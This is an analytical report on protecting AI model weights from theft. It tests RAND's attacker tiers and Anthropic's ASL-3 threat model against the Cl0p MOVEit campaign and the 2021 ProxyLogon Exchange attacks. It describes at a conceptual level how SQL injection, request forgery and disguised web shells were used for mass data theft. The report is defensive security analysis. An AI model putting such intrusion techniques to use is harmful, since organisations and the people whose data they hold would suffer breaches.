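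The figure of five attempts is arbitrary, and a large company may face many more. The scores also leave out break-ins that bring the attacker no closer to the weights. The calculation shows that a defence can work against most attacks and still fail within a few years, but it can't measure a developer's actual risk.

### Whether Cl0p belongs in OC2

The defence also depends on putting mass campaigns in the right tier. A campaign can fit the description of OC2 but exceed the tier's resource limit, which Nevo and colleagues set at about the resources of one person. Cl0p's MOVEit campaign seems to fit the description, since a capable group carried it out and chose its victims by the software they ran.

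Money is the clearest difficulty. The cheapest zero-day in RAND's range of market prices costs $10,000, which would use up the entire OC2 budget, and the price Canal called typical is five to ten times as much. A gang that bought its exploit would therefore probably have run an OC3 operation, if the budget covers the whole campaign and not each victim's share of it. A gang that found the flaw itself might stay within the budget if one person could do it in a few weeks, which is conceivable, since many widely exploited flaws have simple causes. But the gang would also need servers to receive data from thousands of organisations, which sounds more like the "major" infrastructure of OC3 than one person's equipment.

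RAND invites readers to find the tier that best fits the details of an operation, and to adjust their security where their threats differ from the ones it describes. A defender of the tiers could therefore accept that an untargeted campaign with a zero-day is an OC3 operation, which would make SL3 the matching defence. This is a better argument than insisting on OC2, because SL3 has a second layer of security, but the defender would have to concede that SL2 isn't enough.

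### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Developers don't have to adopt RAND's tiers unchanged, and Anthropic has chosen for itself which attackers to defend against. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard sets protections for its more dangerous models, such as those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, and meant the security measures to stop "non-state threat actors".

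Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers that ASL-3 covers, including criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, hacktivists, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees, other than sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. The list also includes state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques (i.e., not novel attack chains)". An attack chain is a series of steps, often exploiting several flaws, that takes an attacker from outside a system to their goal.

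Anthropic's standard does name untargeted attacks, but only when states carry them out, and it treats "non-targeted" as though it meant "not novel". Mass exploitation can be both untargeted and novel. If a state used a new chain of zero-days against every company that ran a certain product, the campaign would fit the "non-targeted" part of Anthropic's description but not the "not novel" part.

The policy does not distinguish between targeted and untargeted attacks by criminals. It does exclude about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attack chains using zero-days. Anthropic doesn't name them. Cl0p has used zero-days, but it is much less clear that it has state-level resources or backing, so a reader can't tell whether ASL-3 is meant to stop it.

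Anthropic made the exclusion because it expects its testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. That reason has little to do with how they attack. It makes sense for a group that already has the expertise the model offers, but less sense for a gang that might sell stolen weights or post them online, where people with far less expertise could use them.

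Later documents keep most of this line but describe it differently. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) comprehensively rewrote the policy as version 3.0. In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic said its security programme protects ASL-3 weights against "most non-state attackers", and it kept the exclusion for about ten groups. The two appendices that set out ASL-3 no longer list untargeted state campaigns among the threats it covers. One excludes state programmes that "specifically target us", which would seem to leave untargeted ones covered. The other excludes state attackers with abilities such as new zero-day chains, whether or not they target Anthropic.

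Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, comes closer to addressing mass exploitation. For models that could help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights, such as central control of third-party applications and software updates. A company with this control can find a vulnerable program and update or remove it everywhere. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. For more dangerous capabilities, the policy recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, so it still uses the tiers as a reference point.

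The rewrite also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had come to see as too rigid. Under the new version, developers should instead argue that particular kinds of attacker won't be able to cause catastrophic harm. This lets a company respond to a new kind of campaign without waiting for a new tier, but it gives outsiders less to check. A fixed requirement to patch internet-facing servers within a day, for example, would be easier to audit than an argument about criminals in general.

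Anthropic's baseline standard, ASL-2, included a commitment to protect against "scaled attacks" until Anthropic removed it in October 2024. The removal may not be relevant here, because the term may refer to sending a model huge numbers of questions rather than breaking into servers. The policy's changelog doesn't define scaled attacks, but it mentions them together with distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Under version 2.2 of the policy, ASL-2 still required security that could likely thwart most opportunistic attackers.

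The range of attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop had changed little by August 2026. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still aims to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day chains. Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can currently stop those excluded attackers. It also expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from more providers, some with less mature security than others. This added exposure would be a concern even if the attackers stayed the same.

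All of these documents define success as keeping the weights safe, so the theft of research documents alone wouldn't count against the ASL-3 goal or RAND's scores. Anthropic's policy also shows only where one developer sets the boundary, and others may set it differently.

### What RAND's 2026 report changes

RAND addressed the theft of research knowledge in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker tiers and match them with five new levels of protection for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. They describe the new levels as building on the 2024 framework "rather than replacing it". To protect its insights, a developer first needs a suitable security level for its weights, and then adds further measures.

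The report therefore doesn't change how untargeted attacks rank, but it gives developers more reason to worry about them. It identifies 44 ways to steal insights, compared with 38 for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that a few lines of code can reveal an insight, so an intruder who never gets past the first server could still take something valuable.

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each system and each person holds only part of it. From ISL2 upwards, a developer increasingly limits where complete insights are stored and who can see them. At ISL3, it also formally classifies its data and segments its network. If a server holds only part of a method, an attacker who breaks into it gets only that part, whether they chose the company or found it in a scan, so these measures don't require the developer to guess which kind of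 attacker it faces.

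## What it took Cl0p to reach thousands of organisations through MOVEit

RAND's tier for crime syndicates, OC3, describes an operation with ten professionals, several months and a budget of up to $1 million. If the MOVEit campaign fits within those limits, criminals can reach thousands of organisations without a state's resources. Nobody outside the group has published how many people took part or what they spent. But the attackers left traces in their victims' logs over almost two years and then publicly claimed the theft, so investigators could reconstruct much of what they did.

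Cl0p, also written Clop, was at first the name of a ransomware program that appeared in February 2019, and is now also the name of the group behind it. *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), equates the group with TA505, a criminal operation that has sent spam on a huge scale, sold access to company networks and run a large network of hijacked computers. The planners of the MOVEit campaign therefore had plenty of experience. The agencies estimate that TA505 has broken into some 8,000 organisations worldwide, a figure for its whole history rather than for MOVEit.

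### Testing from July 2021

The earliest signs of the campaign come from Kroll, a company that investigates break-ins. After the attack became public, its staff searched the older logs of clients' MOVEit servers for the same activity. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) sets out what they found:

| Date | What the logs show |
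|---|---|
| 6–18 July 2021 | Someone sends commands to MOVEit servers slowly, probably by hand, and retrieves each customer's identification number |
| 27 April 2022 | Similar commands arrive over about two hours and reach two organisations within 24 seconds, which suggests an automated tool |
| 15–16 May 2023 | The same activity as in April 2022 runs for about 20 hours on a much larger scale |
| 22 May 2023 | A burst of less than 22 minutes collects identification numbers from several organisations |
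| 27–28 May 2023 | The mass attack begins |

The attackers would have known from the identification numbers whose server they had reached, so they could sort their victims and keep track of what they took from each. Kroll linked the activity to Cl0p partly through internet addresses. The address behind the July 2021 tests had also appeared that month in an attack on another file-transfer product, and investigators had already attributed that attack to the group.

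Kroll has "high confidence" that the exploit existed in July 2021, but the logs support a slightly weaker claim. Exploiting the flaw took several stages, and Kroll investigator Scott Downie described the early activity as consistent with the first, according to Urgent Communications' *Cl0P gang sat on exploit for MOVEit flaw for nearly two years*. The attackers could evidently extract some information from the servers in 2021, but they may not yet have been able to install a web shell and take files.

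Help Net Security's *MOVEit Transfer zero-day was exploited by Cl0p gang (CVE-2023-34362)* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw at least one person associated with Cl0p "recently seeking partners" to work on the type of flaw that MOVEit had. The group may have needed outside help to finish the exploit, or the advertisement may have concerned a different product.

Investigators also disagree about when the thefts began. Fortune (2023), drawing on the security company SecurityScorecard, reported that the hackers were already stealing data on 29 March. Mandiant, the FBI and CISA date the first attacks to 27 May. The early spring traffic may have been more scanning. SecurityWeek reported that the monitoring company GreyNoise had noticed scanning in early March.

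Kroll concludes that Cl0p probably had the MOVEit exploit ready when it attacked GoAnywhere, another file-transfer product, in early 2023, and chose to run the two campaigns one after the other. A small group has good reason to do that, since it can negotiate with only so many victims at once. But waiting was risky, because Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, could have found and fixed the flaw at any time, which would have wasted the group's work on the exploit.

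### From a database query to stolen files

Saturday 27 May 2023 fell on a long holiday weekend in the United States, when many security teams had fewer people at work. Kroll had seen attackers time attacks for holidays before.

Cl0p exploited a flaw that allowed SQL injection, one of the oldest kinds of attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. Web applications often build these instructions using text that a visitor typed or sent. A carefully written application treats that text strictly as data. If the programmers have made a mistake, the database can run the text as part of the instruction, which lets the visitor read or change records without permission. MOVEit Transfer had such a mistake in a part of the program that anyone could reach without logging in.

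Cl0p used this access to place a web shell on the server. The FBI and CISA call it LEMURLOOT and say it was written specifically for MOVEit. Its file name differed by one character from that of a legitimate MOVEit file, and it accepted commands only with the right password. Anyone else who requested the page got an ordinary "not found" error, as the internet-scanning company Censys (2023) explained. With the password, the attackers could list the stored files, download them in compressed form, read the server's settings for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and create or delete an administrator account.

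The attackers ran all this from a script, according to Kroll's *Lessons Learned from 50+ MOVEit IR Investigations*. Mandiant told SecurityWeek that in some cases they stole data within minutes of installing the web shell. They didn't have to search an unfamiliar network for valuable files, because customers had already put sensitive ones on the server to send to somebody.

### Disclosure, blame and the later flaws

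Progress announced and patched the flaw on 31 May, at least four days after Cl0p began exploiting it. Security researchers published technical details on 1 June, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 June. On 5 June, Microsoft attributed the attacks to Lace Tempest, its name for a Cl0p affiliate (Rapid7, 2023). Mandiant at first treated the attackers as a new group, but by 22 June it had merged them with FIN11, its name for criminals associated with Cl0p (Google Cloud, *Rapid Response Case Study*, 2023).

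On 5 or 6 June, depending on the account, Cl0p posted on its website claiming responsibility for the attacks and telling MOVEit users to contact it by email.

The publicity led to closer inspection of MOVEit. Progress fixed a second serious flaw on 9 June and a third on 15 June, and a July update fixed three more, according to Trend Micro. These later flaws probably added no victims. Cybersecurity Dive reported in early 2024 that researchers had traced all the attacks to late May and to the original flaw.

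Huntress, a security company, was monitoring customers' systems at the time. Its *Move It on Over* found no significant exploitation after late May, either in the company's own data or in conversations with other companies. New names kept appearing on Cl0p's website all summer only because the group was working through what it had already stolen. Officials initially had a different impression. On 15 June, a senior CISA official told reporters that most of the intrusions had happened in the days just after the announcement, according to The Record's *‘Several’ US federal agencies affected by MOVEit breach*. That would mean most victims had access to the fix but were too slow to install it.

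Huntress' version is more likely because it matches Kroll's logs. Patching quickly still helped some organisations. Eric Goldstein, a senior CISA official, said in August that many had installed the fix before anyone could exploit the flaw on their servers (Insurance Journal, 2023). But they were lucky that Cl0p had not reached them over the weekend of 27 and 28 May, and no patching schedule would have protected the organisations it did reach then.

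Noticing the intruder, the other defence against a zero-day, also mostly failed. Kroll's *Lessons Learned from 50+ MOVEit IR Investigations* describes even organisations with mature security as "helpless", and only a handful detected the data leaving. Large outgoing transfers are hard to recognise as theft on a machine used to send large files. These findings come from organisations that called in investigators, so they leave out any that blocked the attack without outside help.

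### Why Cl0p encrypted nothing

Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files for ransom as well as steal them, but the FBI and CISA say it has relied mostly on theft since 2021. In the MOVEit campaign, it stole files without encrypting them.

Speed is probably part of the reason Cl0p stole data instead of encrypting it. A zero-day stops working on a server once the owner installs the fix, and *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, by Emsisoft, suggests the attackers wanted to copy files from as many organisations as possible before then. Chainalysis (2024), a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, notes that a gang that encrypts the data of hundreds of organisations must later supply a working key to every one that pays. Researchers also sometimes find a way to unlock encrypted files without the gang's key, but they can't undo a theft.

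Encryption also takes more work inside each victim's network. Coveware, a company that helps organisations respond to extortion, explains in *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) that attackers must first find and take over the machines a business can't run without. This takes time and skilled people, who all expect a share of the ransom. Locking a single MOVEit server would have been much easier, but it would have interrupted little besides file transfers, so it probably wouldn't have persuaded many victims to pay.

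However, theft gives the gang less leverage. A company whose data has leaked can keep operating, and it has no way to check that the thieves have deleted their copy. According to Coveware, victims pay in fewer than half of theft-only cases.

Cl0p saved labour on the extortion too. In the GoAnywhere campaign, it had sent ransom notes to individual executives. This time, it posted one notice to all its victims and left them to make contact. Axios' *Hackers target government agencies through vulnerable file-transfer tool* (2023) reported that Cl0p began naming organisations on 14 June. According to Mondaq, it later set up ordinary websites for the stolen data of particular companies, which made the data easier to find and download than on the dark web.

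Huntress suspects that Cl0p had broken into more organisations than it could handle, but calls this a hypothesis. The evidence fits equally well with Cl0p never having intended to do more than copy files.

### How many victims there were

The security company Emsisoft kept the best-known count of victims, based on breach notifications, company filings and Cl0p's own website. SecurityWeek's *MOVEit Hack* reported an early total in July 2023, and the number of organisations grew about eightfold over the next year. The August figures below come from Insurance Journal and SecurityWeek's *Nearly 1,000 Organizations, 60 Million Individuals Impacted by MOVEit Hack*, and the figures after those come from TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations*.

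| Date of count | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 347 | More than 18 million |
| 6 August 2023 | 597 | 39.7 million |
| 24 August 2023 | 988 | About 59.2 million |
| Later in 2023 | 2,095 | 62.1 million |
| 28 June 2024 | 2,773 | 95.8 million |

Emsisoft counted some people more than once in its final total, because it could not identify those whose data several organisations had lost. Its count of organisations is probably too low, because it depends on victims coming forward or Cl0p naming them.

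The number of victim organisations is close to the number of MOVEit servers, but that doesn't mean Cl0p broke into nearly every server it could find. Most of the victims didn't run MOVEit at all, and an organisation that did may have run several servers. Censys saw just over 3,000 internet-facing machines running MOVEit when the flaw became public, and about 2,600 a week later, apparently because some owners took theirs offline. SecurityScorecard found 2,500 vulnerable servers at only 790 organisations, Fortune reported.

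### Suppliers that held other organisations' files

Many organisations lost data because a supplier had put it on a MOVEit server. Cybersecurity Dive analysed the public record up to 1 January 2024, when just over 2,700 victims were known, and found that 84% of them had lost data this way. It identified at least 100 direct break-ins, which led to breaches at nearly 2,300 further organisations.

The remaining 16%, about 430 organisations, is a rough ceiling on the number of known victims whose own servers Cl0p entered. The true number of direct break-ins could be higher, because a company that paid promptly might have escaped being named. Coveware thought in July 2023 that the number might exceed 1,000. On either figure, the gang broke into far fewer organisations than the headline total.

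One supplier, the National Student Clearinghouse, accounted for more than a third of the victims. It handles enrolment and degree records for American colleges, and the attack on its MOVEit server exposed data from 1,009 of them. Another supplier, PBI Research Services, does research for pension funds and insurers. The attack on PBI affected at least 63 organisations that used its services, nine of which held data for others. Through one of these nine, the actuarial firm Milliman, the breach affected more than 200 organisations. In total, the PBI breach affected at least 354 organisations.

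Colorado State University didn't use MOVEit itself, but six suppliers told the university they had lost its data. A spokeswoman said there was no sign that the university had more suppliers than other institutions.

The effect is clear in education. Schools, colleges and related bodies make up 39.1% of the victims in Emsisoft's final count, but Censys found only 27 education hosts among more than 3,000. The pattern is reversed in finance, which ran about 31% of the servers according to Censys' *MOVEit*, while finance and professional services together make up only 13.3% of the victims.

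An exploit's cost per victim looks tiny partly because these chains mean one break-in can produce a thousand victims. If Cl0p entered 430 organisations, the most expensive zero-day in RAND's price range would have cost it about $5,800 for each, instead of $926 for each of 2,700 victims. The higher figure is above RAND's budget for an amateur operation but below the $10,000 for OC2, so the argument still holds, but less strongly.

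A developer that relies on its own security level is also exposed through its suppliers. Its chance of losing data to a mass campaign depends on the software it runs and on the software that its payroll firm, insurers and lawyers run, as well as the software that those firms' own suppliers run. RAND's SL2 includes a review of suppliers' security, but Colorado State would have had to look two or three companies down the supply chain to find some of the servers that held its files.

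### What Cl0p earned

Coveware forecast in July 2023 that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million from the campaign. Very few victims tried to negotiate, but those who paid gave several times the average ransom of about $740,000. At five times that average, 27 payments would total about $100 million.

Chainalysis later arrived at a similar figure, more than $100 million, by instead tracing payments to cryptocurrency addresses that it associates with Cl0p. The group received 44.8% of all the ransom money that Chainalysis could see in June 2023, and 39.0% in July. Ransomware gangs took in $1.1 billion over the whole year, according to TechTarget's *Chainalysis*, so this one campaign produced roughly a tenth of the total. Such totals tend to rise as analysts discover more addresses.

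The two estimates are close enough to put the proceeds at around $100 million. That is ten times the budget RAND assumes for an OC4 operation, its tier for the standard work of leading state agencies. Cl0p didn't have this money when it planned the campaign, and money alone wouldn't give it the hundred specialists or the legal protection that RAND also assumes. But a gang with $100 million could buy exploits it couldn't afford before.

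### Which parts needed a state's abilities

The strongest reason to compare Cl0p with a state is that it held a zero-day, a flaw that nobody else knew about. Cisco Talos (2023), the research arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, called it "highly unusual" for a ransomware group to exploit zero-days consistently, given the resources this takes. Progress, which makes MOVEit, went further and blamed an "advanced and persistent threat actor", a term that security professionals mostly use for state hackers.

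Progress had an interest in making the attacker sound formidable. SQL injection is a flaw that software companies know how to prevent. Jack Cable, a technical adviser at CISA, told Cybersecurity Dive that people rarely ask what vendors could have done to eliminate such classes of flaw. Turning this one into control of the server took several steps and a good knowledge of MOVEit, but Cl0p had already attacked three other file-transfer products and knew what to look for. RAND's experts thought that OC3 attackers could usually find and use a single zero-day, and nothing about this one suggests that it was beyond such a group.

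Cl0p's patience is also impressive, though less so than the timeline suggests. Nearly two years passed between the first tests and the attack, but the logs show only a few short periods of activity, and Cl0p was running other campaigns in the meantime. It could have kept the exploit in reserve with almost no effort.

Attacking hundreds of organisations over one weekend took automation and enough storage for the stolen files. Few criminal groups had done it on this scale. Cl0p needed to steal each organisation's files only once, so it made sense to use up its exploit in a few days. An intelligence service would probably have saved the exploit for long-term spying.

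Cl0p made little effort to hide the mass attack. The web shell was nearly the same on every victim's server, with a different password and small changes to the file name, so once researchers found one copy they could tell everyone else what to search for. The disguised file name and false error page would have fooled only a casual observer. The earlier tests were much quieter and went unnoticed until Kroll looked back through the logs, but they also took very little data.

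The attackers also made little effort to keep their access. The FBI and CISA warn that the administrator accounts created through the web shell would survive if a victim rebuilt the web server but kept the old database. Those accounts gave Cl0p a possible way back into MOVEit, though not into the rest of the network, and an administrator could find them by listing the active users.

Cl0p apparently never went beyond the MOVEit servers, which is the clearest difference from a state operation. Huntress knew of no case of the group trying to enter the wider network. On 15 June, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, contrasted the campaign with the SolarWinds attack and said that, as far as the agency knew, the attackers were taking only the files on the server when they got in, Axios reported. Both statements date from the first months after the attack, and an intruder who had moved quietly into a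 few networks might have escaped notice for longer. But a gang that was publishing its victims' names had no obvious reason to hide such access instead of using it to demand a larger ransom.

A CISA official told reporters that Cl0p's members were in Russia but that there was no evidence they had coordinated with the Russian state, according to The Record.

On this evidence, the campaign belongs in OC3. It took more preparation than one person could manage in a few weeks, but a small team of experienced criminals who specialised in one kind of product could have done every part of it. So reaching thousands of organisations doesn't require a state. Cl0p avoided most of the work that RAND's higher tiers describe, so its success is little evidence of whether it could have done that work.

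### In what sense the campaign was untargeted

Cl0p chose MOVEit deliberately, and the choice selected for rich organisations with secrets before the gang looked at individual victims. Organisations buy managed file transfer software like MOVEit to exchange payroll records, medical claims and other files too large or too sensitive for email. Jess Burn, a Forrester analyst quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, calls the contents of such systems a "treasure trove" for extortion and possibly for corporate espionage. The customers also tend to be large. Of the companies that Censys found running MOVEit, 29% had more than 10,000 employees.

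Cl0p seems to have taken whatever data it could get from MOVEit servers. Easterly called the campaign "largely an opportunistic one", and the victims included a British pharmacy chain, a registry of births in Ontario and an American nuclear waste site. The only connection between them was that their data was on a MOVEit server.

Cl0p collected the identification numbers days before the attack, so it could have put the most valuable organisations first or left some out. No investigator has shown that it did either. Kroll's explanation, that the numbers helped the group organise its stolen data, is enough to account for them.

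Cl0p singled out victims by name only after stealing their data, when it decided whom to press for money. Its June notice promised that it had deleted data taken from governments, cities and police forces, presumably to avoid provoking the authorities. But Emsisoft records that on 17 July Cl0p listed the British and Irish communications regulators among its victims. Even organisations that Cl0p said it didn't want had lost their files, and the privacy of those files depended on a promise that Cl0p didn't keep.

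## How criminals took over the ProxyLogon exploits in 2021

Cl0p attacked MOVEit with an exploit that apparently nobody else had. Few gangs can do that, but any gang can wait until someone else's exploit becomes widely known and then use it on anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Criminals did this with Microsoft Exchange in March 2021, two months after Chinese state hackers began secretly using the same flaws.

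The attacks affected only the version of Exchange that organisations run on their own servers. Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) says that the usual owner of these servers is a small or medium-sized business, and that Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs in its own cloud, was not vulnerable.

### Taking over a mail server without a password

The Taiwanese security company DEVCORE found the two most important flaws and named the first ProxyLogon. People now often use that name for all four flaws that Microsoft fixed together. An attacker needed no password, only an encrypted web connection (HTTPS) to the server, which owners usually allow so that staff can read their email away from the office.

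The first flaw is a server-side request forgery. The attacker sends the mail server a web request that makes it issue a second request of the attacker's choosing. Exchange accepts the second request because it seems to come from the server itself. This flaw alone let an attacker read people's mailboxes, according to CISA's *Mitigate Microsoft Exchange Server Vulnerabilities* (2021). It also let the attacker pose as the administrator.

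The second flaw let an administrator write a file to any folder on the server. An attacker posing as the administrator could put a web shell in a folder accessible from the web and send it commands by visiting its address. The other two flaws gave attackers other ways to do this step, one of them through the part of Exchange that handles voicemail. These three flaws all required a login, so an outsider could use them only with the first flaw or a stolen password.

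Security researchers at DEVCORE started examining Exchange on 1 October 2020 and had a working exploit on 31 December, according to the timeline in *ProxyLogon* (2021). Copying the exploit was much easier than finding it, because the flaws are mistakes in the program's logic, which makes an exploit reliable and, in DEVCORE's words, "easy to reproduce by bad actors". The previous Exchange exploit that worked without a login had come from the NSA, and it worked only on the 2003 version.

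### Hafnium's two-month head start

DEVCORE's researcher Orange Tsai sent Microsoft a report and the working exploit on 5 January 2021, but somebody was already using the flaws. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the American security company Volexity traced attacks back to 3 January and told Microsoft on 2 February. The Danish company Dubex saw its first victims on 18 January and reported them on 27 January. *Detection and Response to Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Bromiley, DiGiamo and colleagues, 2021) reports that Mandiant also saw intruders creating web shells on at least one client's Exchange servers in January.

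Microsoft planned to release the fix on 9 March, with its regular monthly updates. If it had warned customers earlier that hackers were using the flaws, some owners might have taken their servers offline. But other attackers would also have learned where to look for the flaws before a fix was available.

Microsoft released the fix a week early, on 2 March. It blamed the attacks on Hafnium, its name for a state-sponsored group operating from China, and described them as limited and targeted, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exchange Server Attacked By Chinese Hackers*. That description was already out of date, because around 26 and 27 February the attackers had begun scanning the whole internet for Exchange servers and installing web shells on the vulnerable ones. An unnamed government expert told KrebsOnSecurity that this was reckless and out of character for Chinese state hackers, who tend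 to pick specific strategic targets.

In July 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Italian authorities arrested one alleged member, Xu Zewei, four years later at US request. The Justice Department says that officers of the ministry's Shanghai bureau directed his hacking, and calls Hafnium's campaign "indiscriminate". Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Xu appeared in court in Houston on 27 April 2026. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited* said the campaign had compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. According to The Record, Hafnium had targeted over 60,000, so it got into roughly one in five.

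If the American account is right, Hafnium used a new chain of zero-days against tens of thousands of organisations. Its campaign would then be a real example of an attack that is both untargeted and novel, a kind whose treatment Anthropic's 2025 policy left unclear.

### Other groups with the exploit before the fix

ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021) describes four other known espionage groups that broke into Exchange servers after Hafnium did but before the fix came out. Tick attacked an IT company in East Asia on 28 February. LuckyMouse and Calypso attacked government bodies on 1 March, and the Winnti Group attacked an oil company and a maker of construction equipment on 2 March, a few hours before the release. These groups can't have learned how the flaws worked by comparing the fixed program with the old one, as attackers often do, because the fixed program wasn't out yet.

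The attackers may have got the exploit from a leak. Palo Alto Networks found six web shell passwords from the last days before the fix, and one of them was "orange". Orange Tsai had written that password into the exploit he sent to Microsoft, according to *DearCry ransomware attacks exploit Exchange server vulnerabilities* (Loman, 2021), a technical analysis for the security company Sophos. DEVCORE confirmed that the attackers' exploit was the same as its own, but said its investigation had found nothing of concern. Newspapers reported on 12 March that Microsoft was investigating how the exploit had got out.

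A leak from Microsoft could explain the rush in late February. But if Volexity's date is right, the first attacks came two days before DEVCORE reported the flaws to Microsoft, so a leak couldn't explain them. Hafnium may have found the flaws independently.

ESET reported that "more than 10" groups exploited the flaws, which press reports often give as "at least ten". ESET describes eleven sets of activity besides Hafnium's: six by known espionage groups, one by a criminal operation that mines cryptocurrency, and four it could not attribute. Some of those four may be the work of groups already on the list, so the evidence supports at least seven distinct groups besides Hafnium, only one of them criminal. ESET also warns that some groups may have taken over web shells left by others instead of using the exploit themselves.

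The number of victims is less certain. On 5 March, KrebsOnSecurity reported that attackers had installed back doors at 30,000 or more American organisations and at hundreds of thousands worldwide. Its author, Brian Krebs, told a sceptical reader that such figures are inexact because they add up what large internet providers and hosting companies see on their networks. The worldwide figure looks high, since there were only about 400,000 Exchange servers on the internet. Palo Alto Networks put early estimates in the tens of thousands of organisations. By 10 March, ESET had found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, but it could see only servers that ran its products.

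By any of these counts, a state-backed group did much of the mass exploitation. Tens of thousands of servers already had web shells on them before criminals began using the exploits.

### Miners, DearCry and Black Kingdom

The first criminals to appear were cryptocurrency miners, who install software that uses a victim's computers to earn cryptocurrency. ESET saw one operation, DLTMiner, on several Exchange servers on 5 March, three days after the fix. Microsoft reports that several mining gangs that had been attacking SharePoint, another of its products, began attacking Exchange too in the same few days. Mining suits mass exploitation because gangs can earn a little from every machine without negotiating with anybody.

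On 10 March someone published a working exploit on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website, and Microsoft took it down. The security company Check Point reported that attempts to exploit the flaws rose from 700 on 11 March to more than 7,000 on 15 March, according to Futurum Group's *More Security Woes for Microsoft’s Exchange Servers as Threat Actors Get Busy*. The published code may have caused part of the rise, but attackers had other sources. Most attempts probably failed because so many owners had patched their servers by then.

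Ransomware came next. Microsoft first warned publicly about DearCry, which it also calls DoejoCrypt, on 11 March, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Warns Unpatched Exchange Servers Subject to 'DearCry' Ransomware* (2021). Mark Loman of Sophos thought DearCry was either a beginner's work or an early prototype. Its makers had done nothing to hide it from antivirus software. It also encrypted the type of file that web shells on Exchange use, so it could lock its operators out of a server they controlled.

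The ransomware's operators still worked quickly. Microsoft found that on some servers they deployed the ransomware less than half an hour after running their first script. That script copied the server's stored passwords, and the attackers ran it on many more machines than they encrypted.

Black Kingdom was cruder. Cimpanu writes in *Microsoft Exchange servers targeted by second ransomware group* that its operators used exploit code that was already public. In the first attacks, they left notes demanding $10,000 to unlock files that the program had failed to lock, a mistake they corrected within days. Loman reports in *Black Kingdom ransomware begins appearing on Exchange servers* that Sophos first detected the ransomware on 18 March and that the company's analysts called it "rudimentary and amateurish". It could encrypt the same file several times, which made recovery very difficult even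 for a victim who paid. If it failed to send its encryption key to the attackers, it used a fixed key written into the program that any researcher could read. In CIO Africa's *ProxyLogon vulnerabilities succumb to Black Kingdom ransomware*, Loman compares its maker to a "motivated script-kiddie", an insult for someone who relies on tools that other people wrote.

The Black Kingdom operation was unskilled but reached many machines. Microsoft, which calls the ransomware Pydomer, found its operators' web shells on about 1,500 systems. In May 2025, American prosecutors charged Rami Khaled Ahmed, a 36-year-old they believe lives in Yemen, with developing and deploying the ransomware. They also put the number of infected systems at about 1,500, according to CyberScoop's *Federal prosecutors indict alleged head of Black Kingdom ransomware*. The American victims included a medical billing company,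 a ski resort, a school district and a health clinic.

The indictment doesn't quite establish that one person did all this. Prosecutors say that Ahmed worked with unnamed others and that the attacks went on until June 2023, according to The Record's *US indicts Yemeni man in Black Kingdom ransomware attacks*. The prosecutors' count is of computer systems, and one organisation can own several. Microsoft says that some of the 1,500 systems with web shells never reached the ransomware stage. Ahmed has not been arrested, and the allegations have not been tested at trial.

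Even so, Black Kingdom's operators may have broken into more servers than Cl0p did through MOVEit, where at most about 430 of the known victims lost data from their own machines. Black Kingdom's operators used code that anyone could download, whereas Cl0p spent almost two years preparing. The Black Kingdom campaign looks like an OC1 or OC2 operation in RAND's terms. RAND's experts think even amateurs can often exploit flaws that already have a fix, and the campaign's success fits that view.

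The difference in income is just as large. Cl0p took about $100 million, while in March 2021 Loman could see payments to Black Kingdom's account from perhaps one victim. Prosecutors haven't said how much Black Kingdom made. It would have earned $15 million if all 1,500 systems had brought in $10,000 each.

### How quickly owners installed the fix

Microsoft used data from RiskIQ, a company that scans the internet, to track progress in securing Exchange servers. On 1 March, the day before Microsoft released the patches, nearly 400,000 Exchange servers were online, which Microsoft calls the "total universe" of servers. Almost all of them must have been open to attack, since DEVCORE found every supported version vulnerable by default. The last two rows of the table come from Microsoft figures reported by The Record. The final row excludes servers with only a temporary protection, because Microsoft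 counted those as safe.

| Date in 2021 | Servers still vulnerable | Share of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nearly 400,000 | Almost all |
| 9 March | Just over 100,000 | About 25% |
| 12 March | About 82,000 | About 21% |
| Mid-March | 69,500 | About 17% |
| Three weeks after the fix | About 30,000 | About 8% |

Palo Alto Networks made its own estimate of more than 125,000 unpatched servers on 8 March, which fits Microsoft's figures well.

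This patching was extremely fast by the usual standards. Three quarters of Exchange servers had the fix after one week, whereas Tenable's customers typically took more than a year to patch Citrix flaws. Publicity must have helped, since by 4 March the White House's national security adviser was urging owners to patch. Microsoft also made the job easier by releasing fixes for older versions it no longer supported and, in mid-March, a tool that blocked the first flaw with one click.

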